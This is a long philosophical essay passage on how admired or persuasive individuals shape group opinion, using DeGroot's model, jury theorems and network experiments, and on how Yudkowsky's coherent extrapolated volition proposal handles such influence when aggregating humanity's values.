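Carl's speaker reached only the people in the hall, but the following week Carl told his colleagues about the calf, and some of them told their families. Economists and sociologists often use the DeGroot model, which the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, to work out how much of a group's eventual opinion comes from one person.

### DeGroot's model

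Each person in the group starts with an opinion expressed as a number, such as how sure she is, from 0 to 1, that eating meat is wrong. She also divides a total weight of 1 among the people she listens to, including herself. In every round, each person replaces her opinion with the weighted average of those people's opinions from the previous round. For example, someone at 0.2 who splits her weight equally between herself and a friend at 0.8 moves to 0.5. Golub (2025) points out in *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics* that the weights reflect access as well as trust, since nobody can give weight to a person she never hears.

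If everyone hears everyone else, at least through intermediaries, opinions normally converge, because the people at either extreme keep hearing more moderate opinions. One exception is a pair who each ignore their own opinion and adopt the other's, since they will keep swapping views forever. This can't happen if at least one person in the group gives some weight to her own view.

The opinion the group converges on is a weighted average of its members' starting opinions. A member's influence weight is the weight her starting opinion has in that average. If her weight is 0.1, raising her starting opinion by 0.5 would raise the group's final opinion by 0.05.

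In *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Golub and Jackson (2010) explain how to compute these weights. A person's influence weight is the sum of the contributions from everyone who listens to her, herself included. Each listener contributes their own influence weight multiplied by the weight they give her. The influence weights of the whole group add up to 1. People are therefore influential when influential people listen to them. Google's PageRank uses a similar calculation to rank web pages by the importance of the pages that link to them.

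### One admired person

Suppose that Edith's nurse has a circle of admirers. The nurse gives her own opinion a weight of 0.8 and spreads the other 0.2 evenly over her admirers. Each admirer gives the nurse 0.6, keeps 0.4 and doesn't listen to the other admirers. If the nurse's influence weight is *s*, the admirers share 1 − *s* between them, so

*s* = 0.8*s* + 0.6(1 − *s*),

which gives *s* = 0.75. The number of admirers does not appear in the equation. With two admirers, each has an influence weight of 0.125. With a thousand, each has 0.00025, and the nurse still has 0.75.

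If the nurse starts out certain that eating meat is wrong and her admirers start out certain that it isn't, they agree almost completely after three rounds:

| Round | The nurse | Each admirer |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.752 | 0.744 |
| Eventually | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The nurse's influence depends on how much attention she gets compared with how much she gives. If her admirers gave her only 0.06 and she gave them 0.02, the group would take much longer to agree, but her influence weight would still be 0.75. She also can't get rid of her influence by being modest. If she kept no weight on her own opinion and simply averaged her admirers' views, her influence weight would be 0.375, because their views would already be partly based on hers.

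A person can also be very influential when hardly anybody listens to her directly. Golub and Jackson describe a line of people who each listen mostly to the person in front and a little to the person behind. If everyone gives a weight of 0.8 to the person in front and 0.2 to the person behind, and the woman at the head of the line gives that 0.8 to herself, her influence weight in a long line is about 0.75. Only the next person hears her directly, but her views reach everyone further back through that person. An obscure teacher whom one famous preacher admires could shape a whole church in this way.

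### When a large group finds the truth

Golub and Jackson show that a group like this converges on the truth as it grows if and only if the largest influence weight in it shrinks towards zero. They assume that everyone's first guess misses the true value by a random error, and that these errors are independent and average zero. They also assume that nobody starts with nearly perfect information and that the weights people give each other never change.

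This is because independent errors cancel out only if no single error counts for much. Suppose people estimating the calories in a meal typically miss by about 100. If 1,001 people have equal influence, their consensus will typically miss by about 3. The consensus of the nurse and her thousand admirers will typically miss by about 75, hardly better than the 77 it would miss by if she had only two admirers.

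The same thing happens when everyone listens, even indirectly, to a small group of prominent people whose number doesn't grow with the society. A large society with many leaders can still do well if their followings remain connected. Quick agreement isn't a sign of success, because a group agrees at once whether everyone copies one person or everyone gives equal weight to all, but its opinion is likely to be accurate only in the second case.

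The people in this model are naive, in that they don't notice when they hear the same information twice. If an admirer hears the nurse's view from the nurse and then again from a neighbour who got it from her, he counts it both times. But the result doesn't seem to depend entirely on their naivety. According to the survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), groups in models with more rational people also learn better when influence is more equal.

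### Majorities that follow a leader

Groups often settle moral questions by voting between two options. In 1785 the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet proved a result about such votes, now called the jury theorem. Suppose that one option is correct and that the voters are independent, equally reliable, and each more likely than not to choose it. Then the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 voters is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%.

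Now suppose that all 101 voters copy a leader who is right 70% of the time. Each voter's error rate falls from 40% to 30%, so Enoch's argument about minimizing one's risk of acting wrongly would support her copying the leader. But the majority's error rate rises from 2% to 30%, because the group in effect has only one voter.

Partial copying can do most of the damage that complete copying does. In the next table, each voter copies the same leader on some share of the questions, chosen at random, and uses her own judgement on the rest.

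| Share of questions on which each voter copies | Each voter is right | A majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 98% |
| 10% | 61% | 94% |
| 20% | 62% | 80% |
| 30% | 63% | 72% |
| 100% | 70% | 70% |

Karge, Burkhardt and colleagues (2024), in *To Lead or to be Led*, work out how much copying a very large group can tolerate in a more general version of this model, where voters can differ in skill and choose among more than two options. If voters are right 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions, they can copy the leader on up to one question in six. Below that limit, most voters still get the answer right when the leader gets it wrong, so a large enough group will nearly always be right. If they copy more often, the majority will get the answer wrong whenever the leader does.

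### Estlund's reply

Estlund (1994), in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, argues that voters can influence one another or share a leader and still be independent in the sense the theorem requires, though many writers, including John Rawls, have thought otherwise. Voters are independent in this sense if one voter's being right doesn't make it any more likely that another is right. Two voters who always follow a leader who is never wrong are independent, because each was certain to be right anyway. If the leader is right only 70% of the time, they are not independent, because whenever one is right the other must be too.

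Estlund's main example lies between these extremes. A leader is right on 80% of questions. Two voters each agree with him on 60% of questions and are each right on 60%. Estlund sets the probabilities of the possible combinations so that both voters are right on 36% of questions, the figure independence requires (0.6 × 0.6). He compares them with two voters who ignore the leader and are right on 55% of questions. Following the leader has made each voter more accurate without making them dependent on each other, so the jury theorem still applies.

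Estlund admits that voters who follow a leader blindly won't be independent. Someone who agrees with a newspaper's editorials seven times out of ten, but chooses the seven no better than at random, adds nothing to the newspaper's judgement. To be independent, a voter has to be fairly good at noticing when the leader is wrong. She might know, for example, that the newspaper is unreliable about its own advertisers.

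Estlund's example has only two voters and doesn't extend to a crowd. His figures imply that each voter is right on 62.5% of the questions the leader gets right and on 50% of those he gets wrong. If a thousand such voters were independent, between 57% and 63% of them would be right on nearly every question. But the leader is wrong on a fifth of the questions, and on those only half of the voters are right on average, so the voters can't be independent. The leader's successes and failures alone make the share of correct voters vary from question to question, with a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 × (0.625 − 0.5)² = 0.0025. For *n* independent voters, the total variance of that share is 0.24/*n*, which is less than 0.0025 once *n* is above 96. So with these figures, no group of more than 96 voters can be independent.

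Estlund also gives a second set of probabilities, under which he says the voters are independent both when the leader is right and when the leader is wrong. That isn't quite true, because when the leader is wrong both voters are right 23.75% of the time, and independence would require 25%. This small discrepancy is necessary, because if the voters were independent in both cases and did better when the leader was right, they would both be right slightly too often to be independent overall.

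But a large group can judge well without full independence. If followers otherwise judge separately, it is enough that each is right more than half the time even on questions the leader gets wrong. Estlund's voters are right exactly half the time on those questions, so a large group of them would be right about 90% of the time overall. If they were right on 55% of those questions, a large enough group would nearly always be right. So Estlund is right that people can follow a leader without ruining the majority's judgement, though the reason he gives is wrong.

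*Are good leaders truly good?* (2023) argues that voters' beliefs may be correlated when there is an opinion leader, and that the jury theorem can fail precisely when the leader is reliable. It concludes that for a democracy trying to reach correct decisions, "good leaders may be bad, while bad leaders may be good." This could happen if people check what an unreliable leader says but follow a reliable one without checking.

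### Experiments with networks

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, tested whether the structure of a group's network affects the accuracy of its estimates. They asked people online to estimate quantities such as the calories in food. They randomly assigned participants to a decentralised network, a centralised network or a control group, and compared their answers before and after social influence. Influence made the group's estimate more accurate in decentralised networks but undermined its accuracy in centralised ones.

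The damage in centralised networks is what we would expect from Golub and Jackson, but the improvement in decentralised ones needs explaining, since averaging everyone's first guess should already cancel out independent errors. DeGroot's model can explain it if people who guess well are less willing to change their answers. Someone who puts a weight of 0.8 on her own opinion has three times the influence weight of someone who puts 0.4 on hers, provided everyone divides their remaining weight evenly among the others. Stubborn people therefore pull the group towards their own opinions, which helps if they are stubborn because they are well informed.

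Centola (2022), in the review *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, called centralisation the key network property governing the wisdom of crowds. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, showed that the effect of centralisation depends on how people's guesses are distributed before they influence one another. They reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants in 99 groups, working on 54 estimation tasks. On most tasks the first guesses had a heavy tail, meaning that most people guessed fairly low and a few guessed far too high. Groups did better on these tasks when influence was more centralised, but did better with less centralised influence when the first guesses were spread more evenly around the middle.

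Suppose, for example, that eleven people estimate a quantity whose true value is 100. Ten of them guess 100 and one guesses 5,000. If all have equal influence, the consensus is about 545. If one person chosen at random has an influence weight of 0.75 and the others share the rest equally, then ten times out of eleven that person guessed 100, and the consensus is about 223. One time in eleven, that person guessed 5,000, and the consensus is 3,775.

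So the centralised group comes closer to the truth ten times out of eleven, but its error in the remaining case is so large that both groups have the same average error, about 445. Almaatouq and colleagues counted how often one structure beat the other, and they note that a different measure of success could change the comparison. On a question where a huge mistake would be disastrous, such as whether to go to war, being closer ten times out of eleven might not make up for the risk of one very large error.

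Their theoretical model also assumes that everyone is equally likely to end up at the centre. That fits a laboratory but not a political movement, where people reach the centre because others admire them or find them compelling. If people with extreme views also tend to be more confident and vivid, the wild guesser will be at the centre much more often than one time in eleven. If people choose whom to follow by their record on similar questions, it will happen less often.

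### When the opinions are values

The claims about accuracy so far assume that there is a correct answer. Almaatouq and colleagues studied only tasks with an objective truth, and Estlund sets aside the question of whether a political choice can be "correct" at all. The influence weights can be calculated without that assumption. Golub and Jackson point out that the numbers in the model could stand for behaviour that people adjust to match their neighbours', and the calculation would be the same.

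Suppose the nurse and her thousand admirers each rate how much an animal's suffering matters compared with equal human suffering, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (just as much). The nurse starts at 0.9 and her admirers at 0.2. With the weights used above, they will all end up at 0.725. If everyone had equal influence, they would end up at almost exactly 0.2. The nurse has changed one of the deepest values of a thousand people, and we can say so without deciding which number is right.

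If there is a right number, a group whose members have equal influence reaches it only when their errors cancel out, and moral errors often don't. In classical Athens, where even admired people owned slaves, averaging everybody's view of slavery would have left people confident in a wrong answer. If the right answer in the example is 0.7, the nurse has helped her admirers a great deal, but a person with the same standing who started at 0 would have brought them down to 0.05. Concentrated influence is the quickest way to rid a group of a shared prejudice, but it can spread one just as quickly, depending on who is at the centre. The credentials problem is that the group may be unable to tell which kind of person that is.

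When the question is factual, people can correct this. If the nurse keeps overestimating calories, her admirers can read the label and give her less weight next time. DeGroot's model leaves out this correction because its weights never change, and Golub and Jackson acknowledge that this makes it rigid. Fixed weights may be fairly realistic for values, because no label shows how much a pig's suffering matters. People did stop trusting Jean Vanier, but they did so because of facts about what he had done to women. A leader who behaves well but has bad values could keep his influence for life.

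If there is no right number, the group can't be in error, and an objection to the nurse's influence needs another basis. One possible objection is that it is unfair for one person's starting values to count 3,000 times as much as another's. Another is that the admirers' new value isn't really their own. Neither objection is conclusive, since the admirers chose whom to listen to and may be glad of the result. But the influence weights measure the size of the effect, which matters to anyone designing a process in which people's values develop together, such as coherent extrapolated volition.

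*The role of position in consensus dynamics of polarizable networks* reports an experiment that comes close to showing what happens when there is no correct answer. Groups had to agree on a colour, and in some of them one member was set on a particular colour. Of the 41 such groups that reached agreement, 35 chose that member's colour. The member's position in the network made no detectable difference.

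DeGroot's model can account for that. A member who gives all the weight to her own opinion never changes it, and if everyone else listens to her, even indirectly, and nobody else is equally immovable, they will all end up agreeing with her. Her influence weight is 1 wherever she sits in the network. She has to be more determined than the rest, but not wise or even admired. People probably give up a choice of colour far more easily than a view about right and wrong, so the experiment probably exaggerates how easily one determined person could change a group's values. But many people have no settled view on a particular moral question, and they may be about as easy for a fanatic to sway on it as people choosing a colour.

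## What coherent extrapolated volition says about admired and persuasive people

If people who listen to one another can all end up with one member's values, anyone who wants an AI to act on humanity's values has to decide whether to consult people before or after they have influenced one another. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) chose to consult them after. He asked what a superintelligent AI should aim at if its programmers could give it any goal. He thought they should not write in their own moral principles, because they would get some of them wrong and might never be able to correct them. Instead, he thought the AI should work out what humanity would want under better conditions and act on that.

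Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean what a person would want if they knew more. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's volition is box B, because he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was. Humanity's volition is what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they would like to be, and "had grown up farther together". The AI would act only where those wishes agreed.

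### Growing up together

Yudkowsky explains that, under the last condition, the AI should not predict the person you would become if you made your decisions "alone in a padded cell". People influence one another, so a prediction that left this out would be less accurate. It would also miss what he calls "memetic and social forces contributing to niceness", meaning the ideas and habits people pick up from others that make them kinder.

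Alone in a padded cell, Edith could learn every fact about dogs and pigs and still not acquire the nurse's habit of noticing an empty water bowl. She can acquire it if the AI predicts how she and the nurse would develop together. Yudkowsky does not discuss testimony, exemplars and charisma separately, but all three enter the proposal through this condition that people develop together.

He doesn't include every social force, since people's extrapolated volition may judge some not worth including. For example, he says the AI should not go looking for the most appealing trash-talk television show. So an influence's appeal isn't enough reason to include it, but it is hard to say what this implies for Carl's speaker, who was appealing and may also have made Carl kinder to animals.

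The answer may depend on when someone asks Carl. Before the meeting, he might have said that he didn't want a stirring speech to settle his moral views. Afterwards, he would probably be glad that it had. Yudkowsky seems to favour Carl's earlier answer, because he wants the AI to work out which desires a person would want counted before it works out what the person wants. He also says the extrapolation must start from "the foothills of your current self". But before the meeting Carl had never thought about a calf's fear, so he was badly placed to judge what he might learn from a speaker who described it.

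### Weighting people by wisdom

One reader, Samantha Atkins, asked whether a rare individual or small group might have a much better vision than everyone else, perhaps the one most people would reach once they were wise enough. Yudkowsky replied that the extrapolation is supposed to predict this for everybody. He grants that people widely see some individuals as wiser and kinder than others, but he strongly dislikes giving those individuals more weight, which he thinks "smacks of disenfranchisement".

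His main reason is a form of the credentials problem. To give wise people more weight, the AI would need a standard of wisdom. If the programmers wrote in their own standard, they would be "taking over the world by proxy". He also thinks it unwise to rely on people who consider themselves wise. Extrapolated people could vote for a standard, but then everyone would have had an equal say in choosing it.

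He also asks, "What if our best are not good enough?" The AI would then have to extrapolate the best people further, and if that can improve them, it can presumably improve everyone else. This is a good reply to someone who wants to let today's saints decide. It is less convincing if extrapolation makes people better informed without making them kinder, since a cruel person who learns more may just become more effective at cruelty.

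Yudkowsky takes seriously the possibility that only 20% of people would turn out to be nice, and that the other 80% might vote to exclude them or to make sure they grew up selfish too. He doesn't want programmers to rule this out in advance, because they would be deciding the outcome themselves. They could refuse to start the system and try something else, such as extrapolating an imaginary civilisation of varied people who are all exceptionally nice. But he would allow only about three attempts, since anyone who kept trying until they liked the answer would in effect be choosing it.

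### Starting with a selected group

Some critics would start the extrapolation with a small group of distinguished people, such as living Nobel laureates in the sciences. Nobody knows how to record the minds of eight billion people, and many might refuse. A small group of similar people would probably disagree less, so the AI could more easily find something they all wanted. These critics also think laureates are more likely than the average person to become nice under extrapolation, and worry that finer values, such as delight in understanding nature, could get lost among more common ones. They answer the charge of unfairness by saying that excluding people from the first step matters very little compared with getting humanity's future right. The selected group could also choose to include everyone later.

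Other readers reply that laureates differ from everyone else mainly in intelligence, and the extrapolation already models everybody as more intelligent. There is little reason to think great scientists are unusually kind, and some may be unusually vain. A lottery would solve the practical problem better, because a random sample of a thousand people would show, to within about three percentage points, what share of humanity holds a view. It would probably miss a view held by one person in ten thousand.

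Yudkowsky argues for including everyone in the extrapolation by asking what advice he would give al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and sincerely wanted to avoid a terrible mistake. He would not want them to extrapolate only their own chosen wise men, so he thinks he shouldn't choose wise men either. People who favor a selected group may be right that Nobel laureates would be a better choice than all of humanity and that al-Qaeda's wise men would be a worse one, but the al-Qaeda programmers would be just as confident about their own choice.

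Even a supporter of selection can see that a small group might fall under the influence of one person or ideology. A large and varied population reduces this risk mainly because some of its members admire someone else. Size alone doesn't protect a group, since the nurse had the same influence weight with two admirers as with a thousand.

### Equal votes and unequal influence

Refusing to weight people by wisdom does not make them equally influential. Yudkowsky doesn't discuss this problem, so the argument here goes beyond his text. Suppose the AI gives the nurse and her thousand admirers from the earlier example one equal vote each on how much an animal's suffering matters, from 0 to 1. If it averages their opinions before they have talked, the result is about 0.2, wherever the nurse starts. If it waits until they have grown up together, the result is 0.725 if she started at 0.9 and 0.05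 if she started at 0. Everyone has one vote either way, but in the second case her starting opinion has three-quarters of the weight. The vote doesn't show her influence, because every admirer sincerely votes for the value she led them to.

Yudkowsky suggests three measures for judging how far to trust an extrapolation, though he calls them ad hoc and expects to replace them. One, spread, is high when the AI can't predict what a person or a population would want. Suppose the AI forecasts humanity's development a hundred times, with small random differences, and two equally gifted speakers hold opposite views about meat. Whichever happens to speak first convinces everybody. Humanity turns against meat in about fifty forecasts and not in the others, so spread is high and the AI should leave the question open.

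Now suppose a single gifted speaker convinces everybody in ninety-nine forecasts out of a hundred, whatever he argues for. The spread is tiny, so the AI would conclude that humanity wants what he recommends. Yet if he had started with the opposite view, humanity would have adopted that just as reliably. Spread measures how much an outcome depends on chance, so a low spread doesn't rule out that the outcome depends on one person.

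Muddle, which measures how far people's wishes contradict themselves, doesn't help either, because the speaker's followers may be consistent. Distance measures how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as she is now. It helps a little, because Yudkowsky wants the AI to be more cautious about acting on distant wishes, and a view that only a brilliant speaker could get people to accept may be quite distant. But the view that slavery is wrong may also be quite distant for people in a slave-owning society.

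The rules for combining people's wishes could even work in the speaker's favour. Yudkowsky says that coherence, his term for strong agreement between people's extrapolated wishes, increases when they hold their wishes "with stronger emotions or more settled philosophy". A speaker who stirs emotion without giving reasons would therefore increase coherence. A strong and clear wish held by 10% of humanity might also outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%. Because stopping something takes less agreement than bringing it about, a preacher who convinced a tenth of humanity that something must never happen could have a large effect.

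Two days after writing these rules, Yudkowsky decided they might not belong in the AI's starting instructions. That weakens the point about the preacher but doesn't affect the problem with spread.

A defender of the proposal could say that nobody would convince all of humanity in ninety-nine forecasts out of a hundred, because billions of people have rival heroes, and extrapolated people would know more and think faster, so they would be harder to fool. They probably would be harder to fool with factual lies and bad arguments. It is less clear that thinking faster would make them less eager to please a person they admire, or to belong to a generation that ends a great wrong. The defender could also point out that a mathematician with a valid proof would convince everybody in every forecast, and that nobody should object to that. But the gifted speaker, unlike the mathematician, would also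 have succeeded in arguing for the opposite conclusion.

### Gandhi and King

Yudkowsky says the AI would not force people's wishes to agree, and that humanity may turn out not to want anything in the relevant sense. But he sees reasons to expect agreement. Some people disagree only because one of them has the facts wrong or hasn't thought the question through. He also thinks mutual hatred cancels out, as when Israelis and Palestinians may wish each other ill. But "Gandhi loves everyone, and Martin Luther King loves everyone", so the wishes of these two men add up like the light waves in a laser.

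Suppose two groups each make up 49% of humanity, and the members of each wish their own group well and the other ill, with equal strength. The good and bad wishes for each group cancel out, so if the remaining 2% of people wish everyone well, the overall balance favours both groups.

The result depends on the two groups being about the same size. If one has 90% of the people, the other has 8% and the remaining 2% love everyone, the smaller group receives ten good wishes for every ninety bad ones. Its members' strong objections might still stop the majority if the AI followed Yudkowsky's original rules, but the hatred would not have cancelled out. Two groups that dislike each other may also share a hatred of a third, and their wishes against it would add up just as love does.

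Gandhi and King appear in this argument as examples of people whose wishes are easy to combine, but two votes among billions would hardly matter. In life they mattered because they changed other people. Yudkowsky bases the extrapolation on people now alive, so Gandhi and King could influence it only through those who remember and admire them. If people grow up together in the extrapolation, a living person like King could spread love well beyond the share of humanity that starts with it. A living person like Coughlin could spread hatred in the same way, and counting how many people start with love or hatred doesn't show which of the two would win more followers.

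### Looking for agreement first

The undated forum post *CEV* suggests that extrapolating people makes it harder for them to agree. A Christian fundamentalist, a Marxist and an extreme libertarian may treat their neighbours in much the same way, but they will probably vote differently, and if each could redesign the universe, one person's paradise would be hell for the others. According to the post, imagining people as closer to who they wish they were gives more weight to these grand ideals, on which they differ most. It therefore suggests first finding out what people already agree on, then extrapolating from that.

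One commenter replied that the AI would predict what the fundamentalist would choose if he expected the same consequences as the AI does, rather than his angry reaction to being told that God doesn't exist. These choices would mostly concern concrete situations that he would actually live through, so grand ideals might matter much less. Another commenter thought that everyday agreement is mostly in behaviour, because social pressure makes people act alike while their values remain different. A third was more hopeful and expected people to compromise, as they have increasingly done in the past.

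According to the post, growing up together is an attempt to reconcile people's ideals, but it only "obscures the difficulty". Personal influence makes this worse because it is one of the easiest ways to reconcile those ideals. In DeGroot's model, people who listen to one another nearly always end up agreeing, whether or not anyone has given a good reason. A designer who badly needs agreement will therefore be tempted to let charismatic people into the extrapolation, and will then find it hard to tell whether people agreed because they understood one another or because they followed the same leader.

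Looking for agreement first would reduce that temptation, but it would also give more weight to prejudices people already share. In classical Athens, an AI that began with what citizens agreed on would have begun with the view that slavery was acceptable, and would have kept that view unless the extrapolation removed it.

### Progress and drift

Yudkowsky believes that humanity's moral ideas have improved greatly over the past few thousand years, and wants the AI to predict where that improvement leads. He notes that slavery and segregated buses once seemed normal, and suspects that some of our own practices will look as bad to our descendants. Some critics worry that apparent moral progress is only drift. If one society changes its values from A to B while another changes from B to A, people in both will see their old values as worse and believe that their society has improved.

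Yudkowsky says that something about humanity's future is certain to horrify us, just as America in 2000 would have horrified many people in 1800. If he is right, neither our horror at a predicted future nor our descendants' contentment with it shows whether the prediction has gone wrong.

His later account of the proposal, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, has a better answer. He points out that not every change is an improvement, and looks for a standard that doesn't assume we already know where moral progress leads. His examples of valid change come from learning facts, considering more arguments or understanding oneself better. If two societies learned the same facts, considered the same arguments and both ended up with B, that would be some evidence for B, whereas swapping values again would look like drift.

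But if the two societies also grow up together in the extrapolation, both might end up with B because the most persuasive person in either one believes it. Their agreement would be little evidence for B. Wei Dai, a longstanding critic of the proposal, wrote in a recent forum comment that morality is "in large part a status game", and that people rarely admit this because admitting it lowers their status. He also thinks nobody has found a way of reflecting on values that everyone would accept as right. If he is right about status, people growing up together would partly be competing for each other's approval, and the values that spread might be those that made their holders look good.

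### What the later account changes

On Arbital, Yudkowsky now describes extrapolation as giving people the AI's knowledge, the ability to consider all the arguments as fast as the AI can, and perfect self-knowledge with better self-control. He leaves out the original condition that people had grown up farther together, and doesn't explain why. LessWrong's wiki article *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, last edited in April 2026, still uses the original wording.

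In 2004 Yudkowsky called the essay already obsolete, but he was referring to its confusion of two purposes, a starting point for an AI and a description of a pleasant future to live in. He didn't withdraw what he had written about growing up together. An older version of the LessWrong article, which said that he considered the proposal obsolete almost immediately, could therefore mislead readers.

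Without that condition, nobody can win followers during the extrapolation, but people would still start with the values they got from parents, preachers and heroes. The arguments would also have to reach them in some form. On Arbital, Yudkowsky imagines a person who wants revenge on a rival family and changes his mind after a long talk with somebody about what revenge does to civilisations. If the result depended on how well the speaker talked, the AI would have to choose a speaker, and charisma would matter again.

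The later account still gives every living person equal weight, including small children and uncontacted tribes. One reader objected in a comment that equal weight is a less natural starting point than it looks. A rich person might think weight should depend on present influence, and somebody with many children might want a share for future generations. Equal weight would also reduce the influence of nearly all the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs. Admired people would lose influence too, unless growing up together restored it.

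A note that Yudkowsky added to Arbital in 2023 describes how equal weight can go wrong even among people who never influence one another. He had recommended a bargaining scheme by the philosopher Nick Bostrom as a way to protect minorities with strong wishes, and he credits Thomas Cederborg with noticing a flaw in it. If the parties can't agree, the scheme picks one of them at random to decide everything. Suppose that 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is a hundred times as bad as heaven is good. For the other 99%, a 1% chance of −100 outweighs a 99% chance of +1. They would do better to let the 1% use all the world's resources as they liked, in return for not creating hell, so the 1% would control the future without persuading anybody.

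To guard against a selfish majority, the later account adds a check based on the extrapolated volition of the project's contributors, weighted by how much they contributed. The AI would use this volition to accept or reject the result for humanity as a whole. After a rejection, the AI would extrapolate humanity again, leaving out the parts of people's wishes that would disregard everyone else if they had the power, and repeat the check. After a second rejection, it would shut down. This gives people unequal weight, but the contributors can only choose among these three outcomes. They are not a random group, though, and if a charismatic founder had recruited most of them, the check would partly reflect the founder's values.

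Recent writers still treat coherent extrapolated volition as a starting point but do not adopt it as a plan. *Time to Think About ASI Constitutions*, a forum post about how to direct a superintelligent AI, discusses it under the heading "Prior Attempts & Their Limitations".

### Deferring to one's extrapolated self

The proposal might seem to create an ideal moral adviser. Tess could ask the AI what she would think about eating meat if she were wiser, and believe the answer. The AI would start from her own values, so she would have less reason to fear that someone else was imposing theirs.

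A reader asked Yudkowsky what happens if someone disagrees with the AI. He answered that he would be under no obligation to change his mind. The AI might know something he didn't, but the extrapolation might also be mistaken, or his own extrapolated volition might differ from humanity's. He says the AI would have no moral authority, and he thinks it would harm people by arguing with them or even showing them its reasoning. He thinks we should "invent our own philosophies" so that we can eventually grow up and make these decisions by direct vote.

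Otherwise, he warns, people may one day ask their volition a question and learn that the only way they know to answer it is to ask. Suppose Tess starts taking every moral question to the AI. To answer her, the AI has to predict what she would conclude after years of thought. But if she has stopped thinking about such questions, it will predict that she would ask the AI. Like Gary with Google Morals, she has lost the ability to judge for herself, so the AI has no judgment of hers left to extrapolate.

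This sounds like pessimism about moral deference, but Yudkowsky still wants the AI to act on its conclusions. In Howell's terms, humanity would defer in action but not in belief. That may be reasonable in an emergency, which is how Yudkowsky describes the AI's job, but it would be hard to sustain because people could work out much of what the AI had concluded from what it did. People already defer to moral advice from AI, though not blindly (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026, *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*), and an AI that claimed to know what each of them would think on reflection would be harder to resist.

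Yudkowsky's warning also applies to deference inside the extrapolation, although he doesn't say so. If the nurse's thousand admirers settled their moral questions by asking her, the AI would get her opinion from each of them as well as from her, even if it extrapolated them separately for fifty years.

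## Rules for letting personal influence into an idealised process

If an extrapolation leaves out the ways people influence one another, Edith never learns from the nurse. If it lets everything in, one gifted speaker may settle humanity's values. A designer could look for a rule between these extremes, and there are at least six candidates:

1. Arguments only: people hear one another's arguments without learning who made them or hearing the delivery.
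2. The opposite test: an influence counts only if the same speaker, arguing the opposite, would not have moved the listener just as much.
3. Deference as a placeholder: a listener may rely on someone's word until she understands the reasons herself.
4. Rival exemplars: people may follow those they admire, but the process shows each of them many others.
5. A cap: nobody's influence weight may exceed a fixed limit.
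6. Own choice: the idealised people choose the rule.

Writers on ordinary persuasion have defended rules similar to several of these, usually for cases where one person is trying to change another's mind. An AI running an extrapolation could do things no speaker can, such as hiding who made an argument or replaying a speech with its message reversed, so some of the usual objections matter less here.

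### Arguments only

The philosopher Vid Simoniti describes an "objective style" of persuasion, in which speakers present evidence impartially and keep their own position separate from their arguments. McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, doubts that speakers can manage this face to face. He borrows a case from Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, in which a father bombards his daughter Claire with arguments for going to law school instead of studying philosophy. Even if the arguments are good and it is rational for Claire to accept them, Tsai thinks her father can still wrong her by using them to pressure her when she needs to think for herself. On Tsai's account, giving reasons can be paternalistic when it is motivated by distrust of the other person's judgement, conveys that distrust, and intrudes on a matter that is hers to decide.

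An extrapolation could give Claire the same arguments on an unsigned sheet, so she wouldn't see her father's disappointment. But it could still give her forty reasons for law school before she had thought about the question. To avoid that, the AI would have to know how far she had got in her own thinking. Somebody would also have to choose which arguments to include. McKenna points out that a historian can write in a neutral style and still mislead readers by picking only the facts that favour his hero. Kelters (2022), in *Understanding the Ethics of Changing Moral Dispositions*, imagines a woman who makes herself a racist by watching only reports of wrongdoing by members of one race. This rule would allow all the reports, because each is true and none depends on who presents it.

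The rule would also exclude reasons that depend on how somebody presents them. In 2015 a three-year-old refugee, Aylan Kurdi, drowned crossing the Mediterranean, and photographs of his body weakened calls to stop rescuing refugees, at least for a time. Kelters notes that few people learned much from the photographs, because the press had already reported such deaths widely. If the process replaced the photographs with the premise that refugee children drown at sea, it would keep only what people already knew. McKenna makes a similar point about a film of factory farming that has hardly any narration. The film gives viewers reasons without stating them, and a viewer who changes her mind responds no less rationally than someone who follows an argument.

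The designer of an idealised process could admit pictures as well as arguments. Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, follows Regina Rini in holding that a picture can offer a reason if both sides understand that one of them is trying to change the other's mind. According to Galley, Rini's broader view is that a persuader should treat people as users of reasons, not as bundles of preferences to control. But a rule that allows pictures also allows the calf in Carl's speech, which the speaker chose for its effect.

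The rule also disadvantages people whose evidence is their own experience. If Peter's housemates gave their verdict on an unsigned sheet, he would have no reason to believe it.

Arguments alone may also fail to persuade people who have other reasons for their beliefs. Marshall argues in *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful* that people keep many political beliefs largely for personal reasons, such as staying close to their friends. A persuader who ignores those reasons is insensitive. One who raises them openly is uncivil, because doing so suggests the other person hasn't thought properly. One who works on them without saying so is manipulative. An unsigned sheet always leaves them out, so it would do little to persuade a veteran whose standing at home depended on Pétain's good name. An extrapolation could at least let him change his mind without his neighbours finding out.

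### The opposite test

Flanigan asked whether the racist whom King won over would have followed King back to slavery if King had argued for it. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, considers a similar criterion, which he credits to a discussion with Carl Shulman. Under this criterion, it counts against a method of persuasion if the method would have worked whatever its content.

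The test does well with the charismatic and plain speakers in the invented hall of a thousand people, because it removes exactly the agreement that shows nothing about which view is sound. Suppose that the unsound view is the opposite of the sound one, and that anyone who would accept the unsound view from a speaker would also accept the sound one from him. When both speakers argue for the sound view, the test discards 800 of the charismatic speaker's 900 converts and 200 of the plain speaker's 500, leaving 100 and 300. If they had argued for the unsound view, it would have discarded all their converts.

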